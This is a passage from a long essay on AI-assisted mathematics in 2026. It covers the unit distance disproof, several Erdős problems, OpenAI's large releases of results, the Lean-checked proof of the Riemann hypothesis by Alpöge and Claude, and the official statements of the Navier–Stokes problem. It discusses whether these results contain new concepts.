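The number 65 gives many neighbours because of its prime factors. If i is the square root of −1, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a neighbour. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which stands for the point (4, 7), while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i stands for (8, −1). Each further prime that factors this way adds another choice and doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32 neighbours.

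However, each additional prime is larger than the last. With k primes, each point has about 2^k neighbours, but the product of the primes grows faster than any fixed number to the power k, and the grid has to grow with that product. The number of neighbours therefore increases without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the number of unit distances is at most n to a power that approaches 1 as n grows.

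In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It proved that, for some fixed ε greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof, which they checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

The main idea is to get many choices from one prime instead of using ever larger primes. If we include i, 17 has two factors, 4 + i and 4 − i. If we also include √2, 17 has four factors, which form two pairs and give two choices. Such a number system is called a number field. Its degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one member, which is two with i and four with both i and √2. The simplified proof uses an infinite sequence of fields in which the prime 101 has as many factors as the degree allows.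 In a field of degree 2f, these factors form f pairs.

The proof then has to deal with three difficulties. One is that in many number fields the factors of a prime are ideals, which mathematicians introduced in the 19th century to make factorisation work where ordinary numbers fail. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and if two ideals are in the same class, one is the other multiplied by a number. If k copies in total are taken from each of the f pairs of factors, there are k + 1 ways to divide them between the two factors in a pair, and so (k + 1)^f combinations. If there are h classes, at least (k + 1)^f / h of these combinations share a class. Comparing them with one another gives at least that many numbers of absolute value 1, each of which is a step of length 1 in the plane.

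The number of classes could also grow fast enough to cancel this gain. The proof avoids this with a 1960s construction by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, which provides fields of growing degree that stay unusually simple. In the version by Alon and colleagues, h is at most r^(2f), where r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510. This gives at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f steps of length 1. Since r stays the same as f grows, choosing a large enough k makes the number of steps grow exponentially at any rate the rest of the proof needs.

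Finally, any circle in the plane contains infinitely many members of these fields, so one can't take all those inside it. Each member has f positions in the plane, depending on the signs chosen for its square roots. For instance, 1 + √2 is about 2.41, but taking the negative root gives about −0.41. Together, a member's f positions give a point in 2f dimensions, and the points from suitable members form a well-spaced grid. One takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only one position of each. The fields are of a special type in which a number with absolute value 1 in one position has absolute value 1 in all of them. A unit step in the plane is therefore also a short step in the grid, and enough of these steps stay inside the region.

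The set then has at most A^f points, and each point has on average at least B^f neighbours, up to a factor of 2, for some constants A and B greater than 1. B^f is the same power of A^f for every f. Erdős's grid lacks this property because its number of points grows too fast.

The first explicit value of ε was about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, n must have more than 10³⁷ digits before n^ε reaches 10. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon raised ε to about 0.014 by sharpening every step. The best upper bound on the number of unit distances is still on the order of n^(4/3), so the true exponent remains unknown.

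### Whether the proof contains a new concept

Most of the ideas came from earlier work. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about classes to a method that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used on a different question. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers of fields in which infinitely many primes split completely. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. According to Alon and colleagues, the new parts are the choice to let the degree go to infinity in this problem and the two lemmas that turn the resulting fields into points in the plane.

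I don't think this is a new concept like Turing's machine or homology, because the proof uses only objects that number theorists had already named. But the connection was far from obvious, and most experts probably believed the conjecture, so few had a reason to look for a counterexample. In its reasoning log, the model considered that very high degree might be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance.

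People did little of the discovery but much of the later work. Sawin reports that Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to improve the exposition. The original argument used many primes at once, and Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough. *Erdos90*, posted by plby on the code-sharing site GitHub, provides a formal Lean proof of the counterexample.

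### Numbers and a random walk

The Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier in 2026 had received less attention. Moradifam describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof that resolved problem #728. The mathematician Nat Sothanaphan then translated the checked proof into an ordinary, readable argument.

Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro Problem #1196, which concerns primitive sets, or sets of numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The claim is that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a, where log is the natural logarithm, can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows.

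The link to probability is clearest in a version of the argument that starts at a whole number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime power that divides it. From 12, the choices are 2, 3 and 4. The probability is log 2 / log 12, about 28%, for each of 2 and 4, and log 3 / log 12, about 44%, for 3. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12, and the same rule works for every whole number above 1.

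Each number on such a walk divides all the numbers before it. No member of a primitive set divides another, so the walk can visit the set at most once. The probabilities of visiting the different members therefore add up to at most 1.

The walk's starting point must be chosen so that the probability of visiting a is close to 1/(a log a). For a very large limit N, the walk starts at each number n up to N with probability about 1/(n log N), so it starts at a with probability about 1/(a log N). Otherwise, it can reach a only by stepping down from a larger multiple of a. If the walk visits each larger number m with probability about 1/(m log m), standard estimates of how common primes are show that these steps contribute about 1/(a log a) − 1/(a log N). The total is about 1/(a log a), with a relative error that shrinks as a grows. The sum of 1/(a log a) over a primitive set of large numbers is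 therefore at most slightly more than 1.

This proof is much simpler than the one about unit distances, but it is harder to say whether it contains a new concept. The identity for logarithms and the theory of random walks are both old. But mathematicians can define the walk in two sentences and reuse it on other questions about divisibility. If they do that often enough, they will probably name it and treat it as a concept, though the Erdős problem counts as solved whether or not they do.

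### Ten results in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

Four of the ten are mainly bounds. One gives an upper limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, another gives an upper limit on the size of certain error-correcting codes, and a third gives a minimum size for circuits that compute a particular algebraic expression. The fourth is about Ramsey numbers with k colours instead of two. It shows that the number of points needed to force a triangle of a single colour grows faster than any exponential in k.

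Two other results depend on finding an object. One shows that some group, in the algebraic sense, is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a certain way. The other disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that an associated algebraic structure uniquely determines each group of a certain kind.

The remaining four results settle general statements. The proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose only interior whole-number point is its centre of mass. Another proof, on a question related to cryptography, shows that finding even an approximately closest point in a lattice is hard. The other two concern quantum games and two conjectures about graphs.

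No single example can prove the general statements or the upper bounds, so these results are harder to dismiss as searches for examples. Their proofs can still rely on earlier ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Miller called this research misconduct. The key step for non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary".

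OpenAI initially claimed that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. How long a problem has been open doesn't show how novel a solution is, because the recent literature may contain most of a solution that nobody has put together.

### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a far larger set of results from another unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. One family can contain a principal result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so figures of around 700 count manuscripts, and the number of separate problems solved is much smaller.

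The 372 families amount to about 9 for every 100 problems posed. This isn't an exact success rate, because one family may answer several problems. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* also reports a claimed solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. According to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician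 at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

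The low number of withdrawals, three out of 722, mostly reflects how much had been checked by then. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians had to judge more than correctness. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. If experts can't follow a proof, they can't tell whether it contains a new concept, even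 when Lean has accepted it.

### Existential and structural results

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) separates two kinds of answer to a mathematical problem. An existential answer is an object with a required property, such as a cap set or a counterexample. A "universal or structural" answer is a new theory that reorganises a subject. His main example of the second kind is Évariste Galois's use of groups to explain why some equations of the fifth degree have solutions in terms of roots and others don't, which no list of solved equations could have explained.

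Gangloff uses "universal" to refer to an organising theory. In logic, a universal statement is one about all cases, such as "no packing of balls is denser than this", and proving one doesn't require a new theory. The bound on five grid points is universal in this logical sense, and its proof only counts lines through a point.

Gangloff finds that "essentially every headline result" of self-directed AI discovery is existential. By self-directed he means that the system chooses what to look for, so the claim doesn't cover proofs of statements supplied by someone else. This restriction makes the finding much weaker than it first appears, because it excludes nearly everything in the table, arguably including FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, whose users specified the kind of object to look for. He also argues from examples rather than counting results.

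If we drop the restriction and apply the finding to AI mathematics in general, it fits the record up to the spring of 2026 fairly well. It also fits the unit distance counterexample and OpenAI's September claim, reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. But it doesn't fit Ehrhart's conjecture, the upper bounds on sphere packing or, if the October claims hold up, the Kakeya result. These are statements about all cases, and none is an organising theory, so they fall into neither of Gangloff's two categories.

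His view still holds in a narrower form: AI systems now prove general theorems as well as find examples, but none of the announced results is a theory that reorganises a subject. A closer reading of the October manuscripts could change even this. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in them, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release contains self-directed work that one could sort by Gangloff's test, though posing a specific question is much less than developing a theory.

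Gangloff also suggests how to recognise a new concept. It is usually short, and people reuse it to prove things they couldn't prove before, whereas a counterexample is usually long and specific to one problem. He knows of no new basic concept that came from AI search alone.

No definition or theory proposed by an AI system has a record of use comparable to that of the method behind the unit distance proof, a technique that a model built from existing concepts. OpenAI lists five later papers, all written by people, that build on this method. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The numbers from 1 to n have few different sums of two members but many different products, while the first n powers of 2 have many different sums but few different products. The conjecture was that any set of n real numbers must have close to n² different sums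 or close to n² different products. The other papers apply related ideas to problems in geometry and computer science.

### What the record leaves out

One reason for the lack of new definitions is that AI companies mostly test their systems on lists of problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the unit distance proof came from an evaluation on a collection of Erdős problems. The October manuscripts came from the evaluation on 4,000 problems. Such an evaluation can produce a new concept only as a by-product of an answer.

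Failures are also missing from most of the record. When OpenAI announced its ten results, it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without solving, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the most impressive results have come from companies that disclosed little about how they obtained them. The October release was better because it gave the number of problems posed. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. With that list, readers could check whether the failures are concentrated among problems that experts expect to need new concepts.

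Even the successes are hard to evaluate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of open problems, raises the question of whether the solved Erdős problems matter and how hard anyone had previously tried to solve them. Solving a hundred neglected problems may show less ability than solving a single problem on which many experts had failed.

A problem can also be listed as open after it has been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his website only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, regards literature search as one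 of the most valuable uses of AI in mathematics. But anyone counting the problems whose status changed would have wrongly recorded ten new solutions.

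## The Riemann hypothesis, a fixed statement expected to need new mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous example of the middle case, a problem with a fixed statement that experts expected to need new mathematics. Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. There is little doubt about what Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, but it is much less clear whether they needed a new concept.

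### What the hypothesis states

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ... At s = 2, the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying the numbers 1/(1 − 1/p^s), one for each prime p, gives the same value, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers s = a + bi, where a is the real part.

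The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, including one near 1/2 + 14.13i. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line called the critical line. Knill (2026), in *Sarnak's talk of April 15, 2026*, recounts that Riemann found some small zeros with pencil and paper and was more interested in how common primes are than in the hypothesis.

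The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. The smallest positive number divisible by every whole number from 1 to 10 is 2,520, and its natural logarithm is about 7.8. For the numbers up to 100, the logarithm is about 94.0, and for those up to 1,000, it is about 996.7. In general, for the numbers up to n, the logarithm stays close to n. The gap between the two depends on how the primes are spread out. According to the hypothesis, this gap never grows much faster than √n. At n = 1,000, the gap is about 3.3, while √n is about 31.6.

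Each zero adds a wave to this gap, and the wave's height grows like n^a, where a is the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave about 10^60 high around n = 10^100, ten billion times the roughly 10^50 that the hypothesis allows. Zeros off the line come in mirrored pairs, so one with real part 0.6 would have a partner with real part 0.4. To prove the hypothesis, it is therefore enough to show that no zeros lie to the right of the line.

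### Why people expected new mathematics

Sarnak (2004), in *Problems of the Millennium*, contrasted the hypothesis with Fermat's Last Theorem. Gerhard Frey, Jean-Pierre Serre and Kenneth Ribet had connected Fermat's theorem to a mainstream conjecture about modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions, so Andrew Wiles knew which conjecture to attack. The Riemann hypothesis had no comparable link, although people had tried many approaches. Connes (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, surveyed 165 years of these approaches, from classical analysis to geometry and physics, and added one of his own.

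Terence Tao gave the usual view in a March 2026 interview quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. He said people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because "we're pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created". He added that somebody might instead find a new connection between two areas of mathematics that had seemed unrelated. A proof that joined known theories in this way would fit his prediction without containing a new concept.

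Few people expected a proof soon. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes a remark attributed to Tao, made 35 days before the announcement, that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and might be solved in about 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date was in the 2040s as late as July and was still 2035 a week before the proof. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Claude itself, asked about a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

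In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200.

These forecasts were about dates, so their failure doesn't show that people were wrong about the need for new mathematics. The hypothesis may never have needed a new concept, or Alpöge and Claude may have found one much faster than the forecasters expected, and the date of the proof fits both explanations equally well.

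### From August to November 2026

In August 2026 Claude raised the proved share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This share is the proportion of zeros up to a given height that lie on the line, as the height increases without limit. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, thought the proof seemed to contain a new idea.

Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not settle the hypothesis, because there could still be rare zeros off it. Perfect squares, for example, make up 0% of the whole numbers in this sense because they get rarer and rarer, yet there are infinitely many of them.

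OpenAI's release of 6 October contained a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the gap in the logarithm example would grow no faster than about n^0.9, which is far more than √n but much less than n.

Alpöge's timeline for his own proof starts on the same day, with what thezvi calls OpenAI's announcement of the "Stepanov determinant", named after a method for solving a simpler version of the problem. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises the later entries. Alpöge turned to sums over primes on 20 October, he and Claude made the breakthrough by combining several methods on 15 November, and they reached a generalized version of the hypothesis on 16 November. The work took about six weeks, although Alpöge had been preparing for it since he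 was a student.

He announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code. The note also gave an enormous page count for a written version, which many news reports repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said this had been a joke and apologised for the reactions to it.

Hours after the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a separate 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that several people used AI models to find problems in the draft within about eight hours. Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready. If someone can repair it, mathematicians will be able to compare the concepts Masullo used with those in the AI-assisted proof.

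### From a limit on primes to the zeros

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, describes the proof as one hard estimate about primes followed by two well-understood steps.

The proof uses a smoothed count of the primes. Each prime power n up to some number y contributes the logarithm of its prime multiplied by (y/n − 1), and the count is the sum of these contributions. Its main trend is y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is about 0.577. At y = 10 the sum is 9.11 and the trend is 7.25, which leaves a remainder of 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, the remainder always stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is about 1.84, apart from a correction that shrinks as y grows. At y = 10 this bound is about 0.15, and the actual deviation is 0.02.

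A zero with real part 0.6 would make the remainder swing up and down by about y^0.6. An upper bound on the remainder is enough to rule out such a zero, because the zero would cause large swings in both directions. The proof gives an upper bound of y^(1/2 + 9ε) for any small positive ε. With ε = 0.005, the bound is y^0.545, which is too small to allow upward swings of about y^0.6. Ruling out a zero closer to the critical line requires a smaller ε.

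The proof establishes the ceiling only on windows from Y to Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large Y, which is enough. The ceiling applies to a combination of several sums like the one above rather than to a single sum. The combination has positive weights, so the effect of a zero can't cancel out. Once there are no zeros to the right of the critical line, the mirror symmetry rules out zeros to its left.

### Multiplicity and the chain of theta lifts

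The hard part is proving the upper bound, which the proof does by adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. He studied equations modulo a prime p, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of solutions can be from p. For equations like y² = x³ + x + 1, the limit is 2√p. Modulo 5, this equation has 8 solutions, so the difference is 3 and the limit is about 4.5.

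Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a root of high multiplicity at every solution. If (x − 3)² divides a polynomial, for example, the polynomial has a root of multiplicity at least 2 at 3, and its derivative is also zero there. A nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counted with multiplicity. If it has a root of multiplicity 50 at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. If the multiplicity were only 1, the limit would be 1,000.

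For whole numbers, divisibility can play part of this role. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and each of the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 divides this number, so their product, 46,189, can't be larger than it. In general, the number of ways to choose n things from 2n is less than 4^n, and every prime between n and 2n divides it, so the product of those primes is also less than 4^n. This old argument gives only a loose upper bound, since the true product is close to 2.718^n.

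Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a similar tension at the centre of the new proof. It summarises a 15-step account by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, in which the proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. The objects come from elliptic curves (equations like the one above) that have extra symmetries, a special case called complex multiplication.

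Alpöge needed a replacement for multiplicity, which he compares to differentiating whole numbers. A derivative shows whether a polynomial has a repeated root, but whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense. The replacement is a chain of theta lifts. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group.

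According to Alpöge, each lift in the chain plays the role of one unit of multiplicity, and a sum over primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts. A sum up to a million therefore needs about 1,000 lifts, and a sum up to a hundred million needs about 10,000. The guide to the Lean code lists two further tools for the estimate: Galois representations, which record the symmetries among the solutions of equations, and bounds from Iwasawa theory, the study of infinite towers of number fields.

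This is only an outline, and people don't yet fully understand the details. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a 265-page working draft for readers trained in classical number theory, written with three AI systems. It derives the generalized Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality about primes and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which follow the proof step by step. AI systems did much of the writing, and as of 1 December no independent person had reviewed either in full.

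### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

In the announcement, as thezvi quotes it, Alpöge writes that he had the two of them work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem. He then "guided us to the right situation", meaning the setting in the real problem that corresponded to the toy one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude left him in awe tens of times, and gives the chain length of √X as his example.

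Secondhand accounts differ on who gets credit for the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out its length. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the chain as well. The announcement doesn't fully support either account, since Alpöge writes that ideas from the toy version "led us" to examine chains of lifts.

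The difference matters for whether AI can find new concepts. If the proof contains one, it is most likely in the step from multiplicity to lifts, which is described in the announcement with the word "us". Alpöge also calls one of the two ideas in the toy version new and shocking but doesn't make clear who had it.

Alpöge's account is the main evidence about who did what. In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Maier notes that the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the timing horrible and denied any cynical motive. These concerns don't affect whether the proof is correct, but they are a reason to examine the record of the conversations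 before drawing conclusions about how much Claude contributed.

The work differs from OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. Here an expert spent weeks choosing directions, dropping some and recognising which partial results were promising. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a number theorist and an AI system can do together than of what Claude could have done alone.

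### What the checkers certified

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. In Torres's summary, the questions are whether the formal statement has the intended meaning, whether everything compiles, whether the final theorem is that statement, and whether the proof relies on a kernel bug.

The statement was the easiest part to trust, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described it in 2025, long before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. Maier reports that the Mathlib files in Alpöge's archive were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. People also reread the definitions and confirmed that they exclude the trivial zeros and the point s = 1, where the function has no finite value.

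Checkers then combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × log log n. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,878. Anyone who knows what divisors and logarithms are can read the inequality, so they can check what the result means without relying on the formal definition of the zeta function.

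The archive contains 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. Rubinstein compiled all of them without errors and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran similar checks. The independent checker nanoda took about 28 minutes to accept the proof, according to Head Topics. Three more checkers, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, also accepted it. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that the proof relies on a kernel bug like the one fixed in July.

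On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement. The Lean FRO (a non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Some of the slowest checks were still running the next day, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for one of them.

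On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a much shorter version that is easier to check. He wrote it with colleagues and Claude, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented computer, while an ordinary machine can build the new one in one to two hours.

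One of the five theorems is the classical hypothesis. The other four concern a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. An example is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ..., which distinguishes primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 from those that leave 3. Slashdot's quotation from the joint statement mentions only the classical hypothesis. The evidence for the generalized version is that the same programs accepted all five theorems and that Rubinstein explains why the formal statements have the intended meaning.

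Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. On 29 November the start-up Axiom Math announced an extension to some of them, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but assumes three outside results as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

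Before the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Whether the proof contains new concepts

One reason to think the proof combines known mathematics is that its ingredients, Stepanov's method, theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, were all established long before 2026. According to Torres, Tao found on a first look that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the proof as using most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, the achievement may be that a person or an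 AI knew enough of these theories at once to see how they fit together. That would resemble the unit distance proof on a much larger scale and match the second possibility that Tao gave in March.

According to Jay, volunteers who analysed the original code found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, many of them mature theories that Mathlib had lacked. The split seems to support this reading, but it describes the code more than the mathematics. If the percentage counts lines, the final argument is about 1.1 million lines long, roughly fifteen times the length of the entire compact proof. A new concept could also fit in a few lines, as Turing's definition of a machine nearly does.

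The case for a new concept rests mainly on the replacement for multiplicity. Number theorists have long been able to prove things about polynomials that they couldn't prove about whole numbers, partly because whole numbers have no derivative. If a chain of theta lifts does what multiplicity does, someone can probably define "multiplicity" for whole numbers without mentioning the Riemann hypothesis, and that definition would be useful well beyond this proof. The mathematician Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

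Axiom Math's extension to Dedekind zeta functions, nine days after the announcement, gives this reading some early support because it suggests that the method works on more than one problem. But these functions are closely related to the Riemann zeta function. Stronger evidence would be mathematicians using chains of lifts on questions unrelated to zeros.

There is currently more evidence for the first reading, but this is partly because known theories are easier to recognise. A specialist can identify Galois representations in the code, whereas a new concept would be harder to spot because it has no name yet and the original code has almost no comments that could point to it. The failure to find one by early December is therefore only weak evidence that the code contains none.

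Until people understand the proof, they also can't tell whether the chain of lifts is essential. Alpöge expects massive simplifications and suspects that he made some odd choices in the argument. A short proof without the chain would show that the best candidate for a new concept was unnecessary, but if every simpler proof still used it, the case that the hypothesis needed something new would be much stronger. People outside the relevant specialities also can't judge whether the step from multiplicity to lifts was a leap or something that an expert in theta lifts who was thinking about Stepanov would have tried within a week.

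In his draft, Rubinstein has started a census of the published results that the Lean code uses, which could help mathematicians find any new concepts in the code. Once it is complete, they can set those results aside and examine the remaining definitions and lemmas. Some will be bookkeeping that only a formal proof needs. Others may turn out to be known under different names, as David Bessis found with his own definition. Any that are left would be candidates for new concepts, and mathematicians would then have to decide whether they are worth using elsewhere.

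## Navier–Stokes and other cases where the statement itself is in question

The Riemann hypothesis has one agreed statement, so a correct proof answers the question people had been asking. The Navier–Stokes problem, also a Millennium Prize problem, has four official statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved two of the four, but many experts had a different version in mind.

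### The four official statements

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. At each point, the fluid accelerates because of differences in pressure, friction between neighbouring parts (viscosity), and outside forces such as gravity. The problem is roughly whether a smooth flow, one without jumps or kinks, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call such an event a singularity or blowup.

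Stated that loosely, the problem has a trivial answer. Suppose fluid fills all of space and every part of it moves in the same direction, with speed 1/(1 − t) at time t. No part moves relative to its neighbours, so there is no friction, and a pressure that falls steadily along the direction of motion accelerates the fluid. This flow satisfies the equations without any outside force, and its speed becomes infinite at t = 1.

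Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, excludes this flow by requiring the starting velocity to fade at large distances and the total energy to stay below a fixed limit. Lakatos called this kind of exclusion monster-barring, but few people would object to it here, because nobody wanted to know about an infinite amount of fluid with infinite energy.

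To give solvers "reasonable leeway", Fefferman accepts a proof of any of these statements:

| Statement | Setting | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force that fades at large distances and times | For some smooth start and some force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
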